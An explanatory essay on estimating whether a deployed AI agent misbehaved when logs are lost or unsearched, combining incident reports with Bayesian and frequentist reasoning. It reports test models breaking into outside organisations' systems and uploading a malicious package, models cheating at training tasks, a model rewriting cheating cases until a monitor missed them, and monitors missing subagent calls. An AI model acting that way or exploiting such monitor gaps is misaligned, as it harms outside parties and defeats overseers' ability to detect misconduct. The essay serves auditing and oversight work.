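# Estimating whether a deployed AI system misbehaved when no log recorded it

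## What an unlogged event is and what is being asked

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that acts through other software by running commands, querying databases, sending email or issuing refunds. The organisations that run agents keep logs of this activity, but the logs often don't settle whether an agent did a particular harmful thing months earlier. Part of the record may be missing, and the answer may be in a surviving part that nobody has checked. In such cases, one can only estimate a probability, which depends on how much of the record is missing and how well someone searched the rest.

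Developers have faced this question in practice. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three break-ins at outside organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had not noticed them until this review, although the evidence had been in the logs for up to three months. The test runs lacked the safeguards that ship with public products.

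### What the logs hold, and how an event escapes them

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a full activity log as one that contains every input and output of the agent. These are the prompts, outside information such as web pages, the model's reasoning traces (the working text it produces before it acts), its actions and its final responses, along with timestamps and session identifiers. The paper also recommends that developers keep details of each tool the agent used, including whether the agent got access with the user's credentials, the developer's credentials or an account it made for itself. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds permission checks, memory updates and network requests to the list. Other systems also keep records, such as a mail gateway that logs the messages passing through it regardless of what the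 agent's own log contains.

Those are lists of what a log ought to hold. Real ones hold less, and an event can escape them in four ways.

The simplest reason an event is missing from the logs is that nobody recorded it. OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for software monitoring data, makes chat messages, model outputs and system instructions "Opt-In" in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, partly because they are likely to contain personal data. An operator who keeps only the required and recommended fields would have a record that a certain model answered a certain request with 180 tokens of text, but would not have the text. Some actions also have no log entry of their own. In one experiment by Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, an agent with a batch tool ran about 86 per cent of its 1,283 actions through scripts,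 and the logs held one entry per script instead of one per action.

A record can also be lost after it is made, because storage fails or the retention period ends. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing. By the time someone asks about an event from last spring, the operator may have deleted the logs on schedule.

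Some records survive, but nobody has searched them. After the July review, Anthropic discovered that its search had skipped a set of transcripts that also came from machines with internet access. In August, it found a fourth break-in in those transcripts, which had happened in January 2026, again during a test run. Internal monitoring can have the same gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluation group, spent three weeks probing Anthropic's monitoring of the agents it uses internally. METR found that the monitoring entirely missed subagent calls, in which one agent hands work to another.

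Finally, a search can cover the right log and still miss the event. When Anthropic tested some new monitors on the three incidents from the July review, they caught two but would have missed the one in which a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

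An event that nobody recorded, or whose record is gone, lies in a gap, which is a part of the system's past activity that no available log covers. A better search of the logs won't find it, whereas an event in an unsearched or badly searched log is still there to find, as the January break-in was.

### Why a log that passes its checks can still be incomplete

Much of the engineering around agent logs addresses a different worry, that someone might alter them. The usual protection is a hash chain. Each entry carries a short fingerprint computed from its own contents and the previous entry's fingerprint, so editing an old entry breaks every link that follows. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades protection against alteration on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained, and digitally signed. These levels measure integrity, the assurance that nobody has changed what the log contains. They don't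 measure completeness, the assurance that nothing is missing from the log, and a log can have either property without the other.

In an example from *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026), an agent asks to refund 450 dollars, the control system approves, and the agent issues the refund. A moment later, the database holding the approvals crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes. When it restarts, the chain still verifies, because losing the latest entries only made it shorter. Shaw reproduced this in a test by setting a database to confirm each write before saving it to disk, then crashing it five times. The crashes erased the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, and every chain still verified.

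This sort of loss is avoidable. When the system saved each decision before answering, Shaw found none missing across 155,946 requests and 13 kinds of injected fault. But the guarantee covers only decisions that the control system makes, and an action that bypasses it leaves no entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident logging system for agents, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal. The design protects the events that reach the recorder but does not ensure that every event reaches it.

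A second record that the agent does not write exposes an omission. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) describes an invented case in which a firm's agent log is signed, chained and verifies perfectly, but lists only three of the four external emails with attachments that the mail gateway lists. Zhao also cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. Investigators now tend to report separately on whether a log is complete and whether it has been tampered with. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the Hugging Face break-in and gave one account of how much activity their transcripts captured and another of whether agents had tampered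 with them.

Elsewhere in Zhao's case, a storage migration destroys an hour of the server log that would have shown whether a person approved a certain email. Zhao's verdict for that email is "undecidable", because the person may have approved it even though the record doesn't show it. This seems right for an auditor who must rule on compliance. But someone deciding whether to warn a customer or switch off the agent usually needs more, such as the probability that the email was approved.

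### Once, how many times, or how often

A probability needs a well-defined event. "The agent misbehaved" is too vague, since two people could read a perfect record and still disagree. Zhao asks that any claim about an agent fix its policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and the rule for deciding, all before anyone looks at the evidence. A past event should likewise be defined precisely enough that a complete record would settle whether it occurred.

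People who ask "did it do that?" may want to know whether the event happened at least once, how many times it happened, or at what rate the system does such things. The answers can look very different. In Anthropic's July review, the answer to the first question was yes. The count was three incidents or six runs, because four runs of the same exercise attacked the same company. The rate was six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training environments, subagent logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The number of runs involved in incidents rose from six to seven, while the rate over everything searched fell to about one in 69 million. Both rates are calculated correctly, but they describe different populations of runs, so quoting either without its denominator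 would mislead.

A tiny rate is also compatible with near-certainty that the thing happened. If each run independently carries a probability $p$ of the event, the probability of at least one event in $N$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If six in 141,006 runs include a break-in, the probability of at least one break-in in another 100,000 runs under the same conditions is about 0.99. That is somewhat too high, because the four runs against one company shared a cause and were hardly independent. Counting the three incidents instead gives 0.88. So one person could call the behaviour extremely rare in any given run and another could say it very probably happened at least once, without disagreeing.

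### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

Turning evidence into a probability takes one piece of mathematics. The conditional probability of $A$ given $B$, written $P(A\mid B)$, is the probability of $A$ when only the cases where $B$ holds count:

$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(B)}.$$

The probability that a monitor flags a session containing a forbidden action can differ greatly from the probability that a flagged session contains one. Suppose that one session in a hundred contains the action, and that the monitor flags 60 per cent of those sessions and 2 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 sessions, 100 contain the action, and the monitor flags 60 of them. It also flags 198 of the other 9,900. Of the 258 flagged sessions, 60 contain the action, or about 23 per cent.

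Bayes' rule gets from the one to the other. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. For an event $E$ and a piece of evidence $D$,

$$\frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(\text{not }E\mid D)}=\frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not }E)}\times\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(D\mid \text{not }E)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, the odds of the event before considering the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event happened than if it did not. Their product is the posterior odds. For the flagged session, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.02, or 30, so the posterior odds are 30 to 99. As a probability, that is 30 out of 129, the same 23 per cent.

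Writing the rule this way separates the prior odds from the effect of the evidence. Someone who thought only one session in a thousand contained the action would multiply their prior odds by the same 30 and get a probability of about 3 per cent. A likelihood ratio below 1 lowers the odds, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, however impressive the evidence looks.

### A running example

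For example, a company might have run an agent for 100,000 sessions, each a single task from the first prompt to the last action. At the start of each session, the company issues the credentials the task needs, such as passwords, access tokens and keys to other services. The event is that, in at least one of these sessions, an agent used a credential that nobody had given it. "Used" means that the agent presented the credential to some system in order to get in. This includes trying a key and being refused, but not finding a key in a file and leaving it alone. With a complete record, the company could determine whether the event happened by comparing every credential presented in a session with the list issued for it.

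The company has logs of 80,000 sessions, but the logs of the other 20,000 are lost. A monitor has searched all the surviving logs and found no misbehavior.

*Coverage* is the share of the system's activity that the available logs hold, here 0.8. *Recall* is the probability that the search finds the event in a log that does contain it, and the company puts this at 0.9. If the event took place in exactly one session, and that session was no likelier than any other to be among the lost ones, the *detection probability*, meaning the probability that the search would have found it, is

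$$0.8\times 0.9=0.72.$$

The probabilities are multiplied because detection requires both that the event's log survive and that the monitor then recognise the event. If the monitor had read only half of the surviving logs, its recall over all of them would have fallen to 0.45 and the detection probability to 0.36. Repetition raises the chance of detection. If agents had used such credentials in two sessions, each with an independent chance of discovery, the probability of catching at least one would be about 0.92.

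A recall of 0.9 is plausible, though perhaps generous. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's training monitors reliably detected about 90 per cent of known examples of models cheating at their tasks. Anthropic then had a model repeatedly rewrite detected cases while it could see the monitor's reasoning, and about 40 per cent of the cases tested fell below the threshold for a serious finding. Anthropic considers those conditions unrealistically adversarial, but recall measured on known, undisguised examples may still not carry over to an event that looks different.

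If the event took place in a single session at each of 1,000 such companies, the log of that session would be missing at about 200 of them. The monitor would find the event in 720 of the 800 surviving logs and miss it in 80. So 280 companies would have had the event and found nothing. No improvement to the monitor would have helped 200 of those, but the other 80 would still have the evidence in logs they had already searched.

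## What "probability" can mean for a past event that either happened or did not

In the running example, either some agent used a credential that nobody had given it, or none did. All 100,000 sessions are over, so what happened in them can't change. The company's security officer might still say there is a 3 per cent probability that the event happened, but it isn't obvious what that could mean.

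A coin flip raises the same problem. In *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* (Scientific American, 2024), the statistician David Spiegelhalter imagines asking someone for the probability that a coin he is about to flip will come up heads. They say 50–50. He then flips the coin, peeks at it, covers it and asks, "What's your probability it's heads now?" Most people hesitate, then grudgingly repeat 50–50. Spiegelhalter says "your" probability rather than "the" probability because no randomness is left, and he knows the result while the other person doesn't. Statisticians call uncertainty about an open future aleatory, and uncertainty about a fixed but unknown fact epistemic. Spiegelhalter sometimes uses a two-headed coin to show that even the answer people gave before the flip depended on their trust in him.

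So people give the same number before and after the flip. The main theories of probability disagree about whether they are entitled to.

### Frequencies and chances

In his 1940 address *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, the mathematician Richard von Mises refused to apply probability theory to isolated facts. His example was the probability that Napoleon was a historical person and not a solar myth. For von Mises, probability describes a *kollektiv*, an endless sequence of results in which the share of each result approaches a limit as the sequence grows. That limit must stay the same in any subsequence chosen by a rule based only on positions and earlier results, so no gambling system works. In a sequence of coin tosses, the probability of heads is the limiting share of heads. An event has a probability only as a member of such a sequence, and it may have different probabilities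 in different sequences.

Von Mises could therefore say that half of all covered coins show heads. Given a long series of similar companies, he could also talk about the share at which an agent misused a credential, but he could not assign a probability to misuse at this particular company.

Von Mises supported his refusal with an argument about life tables. A man of 40 is an English man, an English human being and a European human being, and the survival figures for these groups differ, so no single figure belongs to him. Broad (1937), reviewing von Mises, agreed that asking about one man's survival is meaningless on von Mises's definition, but objected that this argument is relevant to a different point. That seems right, because the argument shows that anyone who quotes a figure must first choose a group. This is the reference class problem, and it is a difficulty even for people who think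 single events have probabilities.

Karl Popper and others instead treated probability as a property of the physical set-up. In Popper's account, a set of conditions has a 3 per cent propensity to produce a result if those exact conditions, repeated indefinitely, would produce it 3 per cent of the time. A single agent session can then have a propensity even if nobody repeats it. Spiegelhalter thinks propensities are practically unverifiable, but he allows that a few things, including pseudorandom number generators, behave as if they had objective probabilities. Language models normally choose each word using such a generator, so it may be more reasonable to speak of an agent's propensity to misuse a credential than of a person's propensity to have a heart attack. But the agent's propensity describes the session before it ran, and the security officer is asking about the session afterwards.

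David Lewis's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) explains how chances change over time. In his example, someone enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every branch. Their chance of reaching the centre by noon starts at 42 per cent, falls to 26 per cent by 11:30 because they have strayed, and rises to 78 per cent by 11:45. They reach the centre at 11:49, and the chance is 100 per cent from then on. "What's past is no longer chancy," Lewis writes. People who say afterwards that the chance was 42 per cent mean the chance at the beginning, which Lewis calls the endpoint chance.

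Lewis connects chance to belief with a rule he calls the Principal Principle:

$$C(A\mid XE)=x.$$

Here $C$ is a reasonable person's credence before they have any evidence, $A$ is the outcome, $X$ is the statement that the chance of $A$ at a certain time is $x$, and $E$ is any further evidence "admissible" at that time. Evidence is admissible if it bears on the outcome only by bearing on its chance. Just before a coin toss, the results of earlier tosses are admissible, but a witness's report of how the coin landed is not. If someone is sure that the chance of heads was 50 per cent and then hears from a fairly reliable witness that the coin landed heads, their credence in heads should be "not far short of 100%", though they can remain sure that the chance was 50 per cent.

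The principle also yields the claim about the past. Lewis treats historical information as admissible, so once $A$ has happened, $A$ itself can replace $E$. Credence in $A$, given $X$ and $A$, must then equal $x$. But credence in $A$ given $A$ is 1, so $x$ is 1. If $A$ did not happen, the same reasoning gives it a chance of 0. The argument's weak point is its assumption that historical information is always admissible, since Lewis admits exceptions for worlds with seers or time travellers. A later paper, *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, lists the fixed past as a further claim Lewis made about chance, along with the claim that chance is incompatible with determinism.

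Suppose the security officer knew that, before the first session, the chance of at least one misuse was 3 per cent. That chance is now 0 or 1, and she doesn't know which. If she had learned nothing about how the sessions went, her credence should still be 3 per cent. But a monitor has searched 80,000 logs and found no misuse. That evidence is inadmissible in Lewis's sense because it bears on what the agents did, not only on what they were likely to do. Her credence should therefore fall below 3 per cent, although the evidence doesn't change what the chance was before the first session.

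### Credence and the betting argument

Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1931 independently interpreted probability as a person's degree of belief, which can be about the past as easily as the future. De Finetti later opened a book with the words "probability does not exist". According to *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”* (Costa, 2026), de Finetti meant only that probability is not an objective property of the world.

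A betting argument shows why such beliefs must follow rules. A person's credence is the price they consider fair for a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happened. Suppose the officer will sell that ticket for 3 cents, and will also sell, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays one dollar if the event did not happen. Someone who buys both pays 93 cents and is certain to collect a dollar, so the officer loses 7 cents whatever the agents did. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. To avoid one while keeping the first ticket at 3 cents, she must price the second at 97 cents. Arguments of this kind show that consistent betting requires prices that follow the ordinary laws of probability.

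If the session's log is among the 20,000 that the company has lost, a bet on what happened may never pay out, because nobody can show who won. One can still ask what price the officer would accept if a complete record were about to turn up, so the difficulty is practical. Spiegelhalter argues that testing subjective probabilities against outcomes ties them to the world. For example, we can check whether it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. An analyst of lost logs can run few such tests, except on similar cases whose records survived.

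De Finetti also showed why people who don't believe in objective chances can still calculate with them. A series of sessions is exchangeable for the officer if her credence in any pattern of good and bad sessions does not depend on their order. De Finetti proved that she then reasons as if every session independently carried the same unknown chance of misuse, with her credence spread over the possible values of that chance. This gives the formula $1-(1-p)^N$ a subjective reading, with $p$ as one of the values she considers possible. Exchangeability would fail if the company had replaced the model halfway through, for example, because the order of the sessions would then matter to her.

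### What the 95 per cent in a confidence interval describes

Many statisticians would like an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. The most familiar candidate is the confidence interval, which Jerzy Neyman introduced in the 1930s. Let $\theta$ be a fixed unknown number, such as the rate at which an agent breaks some rule, and let $X$ be a random sample of data. A 95 per cent confidence procedure computes a lower limit $L(X)$ and an upper limit $U(X)$ such that

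$$P_\theta\big(L(X)\le\theta\le U(X)\big)=0.95\quad\text{for every possible }\theta.$$

Only the sample is random in this formula. The 95 per cent is the share of samples for which the procedure would produce limits that contain $\theta$. A statistician who uses such procedures throughout a career, even on unrelated problems, and each time states that the unknown number lies within the limits will be right about 95 per cent of the time.

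Suppose the sample has been drawn and the limits are 1 and 2 per cent. The statement "the rate is between 1 and 2 per cent" contains nothing random, so it is either true or false. Neyman (1956) made the general point that valid probability statements about random variables usually stop being valid once particular values replace the variables. He wanted the statistician to decide to act as if the interval contains the true value, rather than to believe that it does, knowing how often this policy goes wrong.

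*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports that misreadings of confidence intervals are prevalent in every population that researchers have investigated, including highly educated people with long experience. One common error is to read the 95 per cent as the probability that a particular computed interval contains the true value. Once computed, the interval either contains the true value or does not, just as a tossed coin that is still covered has already landed heads or tails. *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) describes the interval's success or failure as a "realized but still unknown single event". Most people are willing to say 50–50 about the covered coin, which raises the question of why they should not say 95 per cent about the interval.

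### The lost submarine

Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, answer with an example from the older statistical literature. A 10-metre-long submarine has lost contact with its support ship. Its rescue hatch is exactly halfway along the hull, and rescuers have one attempt to drop a line to it. Two bubbles rise from the submarine, each equally likely to come from any point along its length.

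One way to estimate the hatch's position is to use the interval between the two bubbles. Each bubble is as likely to rise to the left of the hatch as to the right. Both rise to the left a quarter of the time and both to the right a quarter of the time, so the hatch lies between them the other half of the time. The interval is therefore a correct 50 per cent confidence interval, wherever the submarine is.

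Suppose the bubbles appear at 0.5 and 9.5 metres. No bubble can rise more than 5 metres from the hatch, so the hatch must be between 4.5 and 5.5 metres, and the interval is certain to contain it. If the bubbles are only half a metre apart, by contrast, such intervals contain the hatch about 5 per cent of the time. The general formula isn't hard to work out. When the bubbles are $d$ metres apart, their midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere in a stretch of $10-d$ metres centred on the hatch, and the interval contains the hatch if the midpoint is within $d/2$ of it. For distances up to 5 metres, therefore,

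$$P(\text{interval contains the hatch}\mid d)=\frac{d}{10-d}.$$

A quarter of all pairs of bubbles are more than 5 metres apart, and their intervals are always right. Intervals from the other three quarters are right a third of the time on average, so half of all intervals are right. The 50 per cent is therefore correct as an average, but it is a bad guide for almost any pair of bubbles the rescuers might see.

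An interval can also be known to be wrong. Morey and colleagues describe a deliberately silly procedure that takes two measurements and returns an interval containing every possible number if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. The interval contains the true value half the time, so this too counts as a 50 per cent procedure, but anyone who looks at the result knows whether the true value is in it.

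The procedure that is best by Neyman's standard, because it excludes false positions of the hatch more often than any rival, can also mislead. It returns the interval from 1 to 1.5 metres when the bubbles are at 1 and 1.5 metres, and the same interval when they are at −3.5 and 6. Intervals of this kind contain the hatch about 5 per cent of the time in the first case, while in the second the hatch is certainly inside. Both intervals carry the same 50 per cent label, so a reader can tell the cases apart only by checking where the bubbles were.

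Morey and colleagues know of two general solutions. Neyman refused to attach any probability to a particular interval, while Bayesians condition on all the data. If every position of the hatch was equally likely beforehand, a Bayesian takes the middle half of the positions that the bubbles leave possible. This interval contains the hatch exactly half the time, whatever the distance between the bubbles.

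### How frequentists reply

Frequentists can also condition on part of the data without adopting a prior. In *Confidence as Forecast*, Lee (2026) treats the confidence level as a forecast that the interval contains the true value. He scores it with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and an outcome of 0 or 1, so lower is better. In simulations of the submarine, always declaring that the interval contains the hatch scores 0.5, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. A forecast that uses the distance between the bubbles scores about 0.12. For bubbles 2.5 metres apart, it gives about 33 per cent, matching the formula above.

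This works because the success rate at a given distance is the same wherever the hatch is. Lee concedes that this condition is very strong and will not hold in most real problems, in which case he falls back on the original confidence level. The basic idea still applies to log searches. Suppose that a monitoring firm detects 72 per cent of events across all its clients. A client that knows half its logs are missing should instead use its own detection probability, which is 0.45 if the monitor's recall on the remaining logs is 0.9.

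Frequentists also routinely predict quantities that are already fixed but that nobody has observed. Animal breeders, for example, estimate the genetic merit of a bull from the milk yields of its daughters, though the bull's genes were fixed at conception. They can do this because they treat the bull as one draw from a population whose variation they know. Lee (2026), in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, makes the case with a flu test. The test detects 75 per cent of infections and correctly clears 98 per cent of uninfected people. If 10 per cent of patients have flu, the probability that a patient who tests positive has it is

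$$\frac{0.75\times0.10}{0.75\times0.10+0.02\times0.90}\approx0.81.$$

The patient either has flu or doesn't, but doctors still use the 81 per cent probability. Lee thinks frequentists have no reason to reject it either. The same probability model gives 81 per cent when conditioned on the test result alone, and 0 or 1 when also conditioned on whether the patient has flu. People who accept only 0 or 1 are choosing to condition on a fact they don't have. They would also struggle to say how many of 1,000 intervals they had already computed contain the true value. If each interval has a 95 per cent probability of containing it, the expected number is 950.

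This seems a good reply to anyone who says that frequentists can say nothing about past events, but it depends on 10 per cent of patients having flu. If only 1 per cent had it, the same positive test would give a probability of 27 per cent. Doctors can get the prevalence of flu from surveillance data, whereas nobody may have counted how often agents like the company's misuse credentials. Where a count does exist, a Bayesian would normally use it as the prior and also arrive at 81 per cent, so the two schools would disagree only about what the number means.

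A bolder proposal is to apply confidence itself to the single case. Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, consider two independent observations, each equally likely to be $\theta-1$, $\theta$ or $\theta+1$, where $\theta$ is a whole number. The interval from the smaller to the larger contains $\theta$ with probability 7/9, or about 78 per cent. But if the observations are 3 and 5, $\theta$ must be 4, so the interval certainly contains it. If both are 3, the interval contains $\theta$ only a third of the time. A relevant subset is a group of samples in which the interval contains $\theta$ consistently more often, or consistently less often, than the stated probability, whatever $\theta$ is.

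Pawitan and colleagues then imagine a betting market full of well-informed players. Someone who sells tickets on the interval from 3 to 5 at 78 cents is certain to lose money, because a buyer can immediately resell them for a dollar. They call a confidence level epistemic if nobody can make a guaranteed profit when it is used as the price. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, this holds when the confidence calculation uses the full likelihood, meaning everything that the data imply about $\theta$ under the model. A statistician can then attach the confidence level to the one observed interval, though Pawitan and colleagues don't call it a probability. *Statistical Inference for Random Unknowns via Modifications of Extended Likelihood* (2023) likewise keeps "probability" for the procedure and proposes "confidence" for the observed interval.

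The theorem covers intervals for an unknown number in a model that everyone accepts, so it does not directly apply to a yes-or-no question about what an agent did in sessions whose logs are gone. But it shows that a frequentist can defend a betting price for a single settled case, which Neyman did not allow.

### Whether only credence can answer the question

The argument that the officer's 3 per cent has to be a credence runs as follows.

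1. She is asking about one event, and not about a class of events.
2. That event is over, so its chance is now 0 or 1.
3. The long-run success rate of a method is not, in itself, the probability that the method succeeded this time.
4. She has to act on incomplete evidence, and for that she needs a number between 0 and 1.
5. Credence is the only kind of probability left that can supply one.

A frequentist can object that the event belongs to a class of similar events. The flu patient is one of many people who tested positive, and the company might be one of many that ran similar agents. This is a fair objection wherever a suitable class exists. But to apply the 81 per cent to this patient, the doctor must judge that nothing else known about her matters. If a more accurate test had come back negative that morning, the doctor would drop the figure for her, although it would still be true of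 the class.

Later evidence never changes the endpoint chance, so although that chance is objective and lies between 0 and 1, it can't be the answer to whether the event happened. If the missing logs turned up and showed an agent using a stolen key, the chance before the first session would still have been 3 per cent.

Long-run rates do sometimes transfer to single events. Pawitan and colleagues describe cases where this happens because no relevant subset exists, so no available information would improve the betting price. The rate is then a fair price for a bet on that one event, given what the bettors know, and this seems to differ from a well-founded credence only in name. Perezgonzalez (2017), in a comment on the submarine paper, raises a similar possibility, that confidence intervals and credible intervals may not differ in practical use when the priors are uninformative.

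The need for a number is also open to dispute. The Dutch book argument shows that people who state betting odds should make them consistent, but it doesn't oblige anyone to state odds. Zhao's auditor ruled an unrecorded approval "undecidable" and declined to give a number. Neyman would go further and choose a rule for acting instead of a degree of belief. A regulator could, for example, require companies to warn their customers whenever more than a tenth of the logs are missing, and could defend the rule by how often it leads to a wrong decision across thousands of companies. This may well be the better approach for a regulator, but it helps less when a company has a single case and knows something relevant that the rule ignores.

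The most serious objection is that a credence about the event requires a prior, and critics say that priors are arbitrary. Consistency doesn't determine which prior to use. Pawitan and colleagues point out that someone who sees 3 twice and still assigns the interval a probability of 7/9 is consistent as long as they assign 2/9 to the opposite, even though the success rate for such samples is one third. Likewise, the two people who reached 23 and 3 per cent for the same flagged session both did their arithmetic correctly.

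Sometimes there is a good way to choose a prior. If the chance of the event is known, Lewis's principle sets the credence equal to it, and a reliable count of similar cases can be used in much the same way. A person's record on earlier cases also helps show whether to trust their priors. For a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has counted, none of this may be available. The critics are then at least partly right, because two careful people can start from different priors and no calculation can settle which of them is correct.

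But methods that avoid an explicit prior can still require a judgement about what was likely beforehand. The frequentist flu calculation needed a prevalence, and even the confidence calculation that Pawitan and colleagues defend contains what they call an "implied prior", though nobody chooses it subjectively. When Neyman first presented confidence intervals, the statistician Arthur Bowley wondered whether the confidence was a "confidence trick". He said that to get from an interval to the probability people wanted, one had to judge beforehand how likely the possible values were, "the very thing that is supposed to be eliminated". The security officer has to make the same kind of judgement. If she reports 3 per cent, she should also report her prior and the likelihood ratio she gave the search, so that a colleague who thinks she was too trusting can redo the calculation with a different prior.

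## How much it tells us that a search of the logs found nothing

Suppose that before anyone searched the logs, the company's security officer thought there was a 10 per cent chance that some agent had used a credential nobody had given it. The monitor has since searched the 80,000 surviving logs and found nothing, so she should lower her estimate. How much she should lower it depends on how likely the search was to find the event if it had happened.

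### The empty-search formula

Let $p$ be the officer's prior and $d$ the detection probability, here 0.72. To keep the calculation simple, assume that at most one session contained the event and that it was equally likely to be any of the 100,000. A search can come up empty because the event happened and the search missed it, which has probability $p(1-d)$, or because nothing happened, which has probability $1-p$. The posterior is the share of this total that comes from missed events:

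$$P(E\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}=\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

For the company this is 0.028 divided by 0.928, or 3.0 per cent. In odds, the officer starts at 1 to 9 and multiplies by a likelihood ratio of 0.28. The formula holds only if she would investigate any alarm and dismiss a false one, so that the search always ends up empty when nothing happened.

Out of 1,000 companies in this position, 100 would have had the event, and 72 of those would find it. The other 28 would find nothing, as would the 900 that never had the event. Of the 28, 20 lost the relevant log, and 8 still have it but their monitor missed the event. So if the event happened and the search didn't find it, there is a 71 per cent chance that the log was lost, although only a fifth of sessions have lost logs.

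If $d=0$, the posterior equals the prior, because a search that could not have found the event is no evidence. If $d=1$, the posterior is zero for anyone who was not already certain. Between these limits, the posterior still depends heavily on the prior. An officer who started at 50 per cent would fall to 22 per cent after the same search.

The next table keeps the prior at 10 per cent and the coverage at 0.8, and varies only the monitor's recall.

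| Recall | Detection probability | Probability that the event happened | Share of that probability in the lost logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 2.2% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 3.0% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 6.3% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 9.3% | 22% |
| 0 | 0 | 10.0% | 20% |

Even if a perfect monitor found nothing in the surviving logs, the probability that the system misbehaved would be 2.2 per cent. If the company instead recovered the 20,000 lost logs from a backup, ran its existing monitor over them and again found nothing, the probability would fall to 1.1 per cent. The backup would therefore help this company more than any improvement to the monitor.

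The simplifying assumptions that agents misused credentials at most once and that the lost sessions were typical can both be wrong. An empty search is stronger evidence against repeated misuse than against a single instance. The lost sessions may also be atypical, since whatever destroyed their logs may have been related to the misuse.

### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

According to the formula, an empty search lowers the probability of the event whenever $d$ is above zero. The maxim "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which Carl Sagan popularised, is therefore strictly true only when $d$ is zero. The philosopher Elliott Sober examines the maxim using likelihood ratios in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009). An empty search is certain if nothing happened and has probability $1-d$ if the event happened, so it favours "nothing happened" by a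 factor of $1/(1-d)$, which is about 3.6 for the company.

In an example Sober takes from the physicist Arthur Eddington, someone fishes in a lake with a net, and every fish they catch is more than ten inches long. This would normally favour the hypothesis that all the fish in the lake are that long over the hypothesis that only half are. But if the holes in the net are so wide that any shorter fish would slip through, the catch would look the same under both hypotheses and so favours neither. Sober calls this an observation selection effect. Similarly, a monitor that can't recognise a certain kind of credential misuse will report none whether or not any occurred, and running it over more logs won't help.

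How strongly a failed search counts as evidence of absence varies enormously between fields. *Inference from absence* (Wallach, 2019) applies a version of Sober's model to archaeology, with a small allowance for stray objects that ended up in the wrong layer. A palaeontologist might have a 10 per cent chance of finding a particular fossil form that exists, so finding none favours its absence by a factor of only 1.1. The factor is about 1.2 for archaeologists who survey the surface of a site with a 20 per cent chance of spotting a trace, and 4.6 for a careful excavation with an 80 per cent chance.

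Archaeologists often accept arguments from absence that palaeontologists would reject. In the early 1930s, a dig at Et-Tell, the mound that most scholars identified with the biblical city of Ai, turned up remains from earlier and later periods but none from the Middle or Late Bronze Age. This gap persuaded many contemporaries that the conquest of Ai in the book of Joshua had not happened, and a larger excavation thirty years later found the same gap. Wallach's explanation is that a settled population leaves many objects, and that stone, bone and pottery last. By the same reasoning, an empty search should be strong evidence that an agent did not spend weeks breaking into other systems, which would leave thousands of log entries, but weaker evidence that it did not use a stolen key once, which might leave only one.

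Wallach also warns against extending a local result. For many years, the lack of human traces older than about 13,500 years at many sites in the Americas supported a particular account of when people arrived, but discoveries at other sites have strongly challenged that account. The officer makes a similar extension when she applies her 3 per cent to all 100,000 sessions. She has no logs for 20,000 of them, and the search provides no direct evidence about those, so she is assuming that they resemble the sessions with logs.

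Historians call it an argument from silence when someone treats a writer's failure to mention an event as a reason to think it did not happen. The philosopher Timothy McGrew (2014) breaks the argument into three questions, which Milstead sets out and extends in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*. If the event happened, how likely is it that the writer noticed it? If the writer noticed it, how likely is it that they recorded it? If they recorded it, how likely is it that the record survived and that historians know of it? The product of these three probabilities corresponds to $d$. Silence raises someone's confidence that the event did not happen from 50 to 79 per cent if each probability is 0.9, but only to 59 per cent if each is 0.67.

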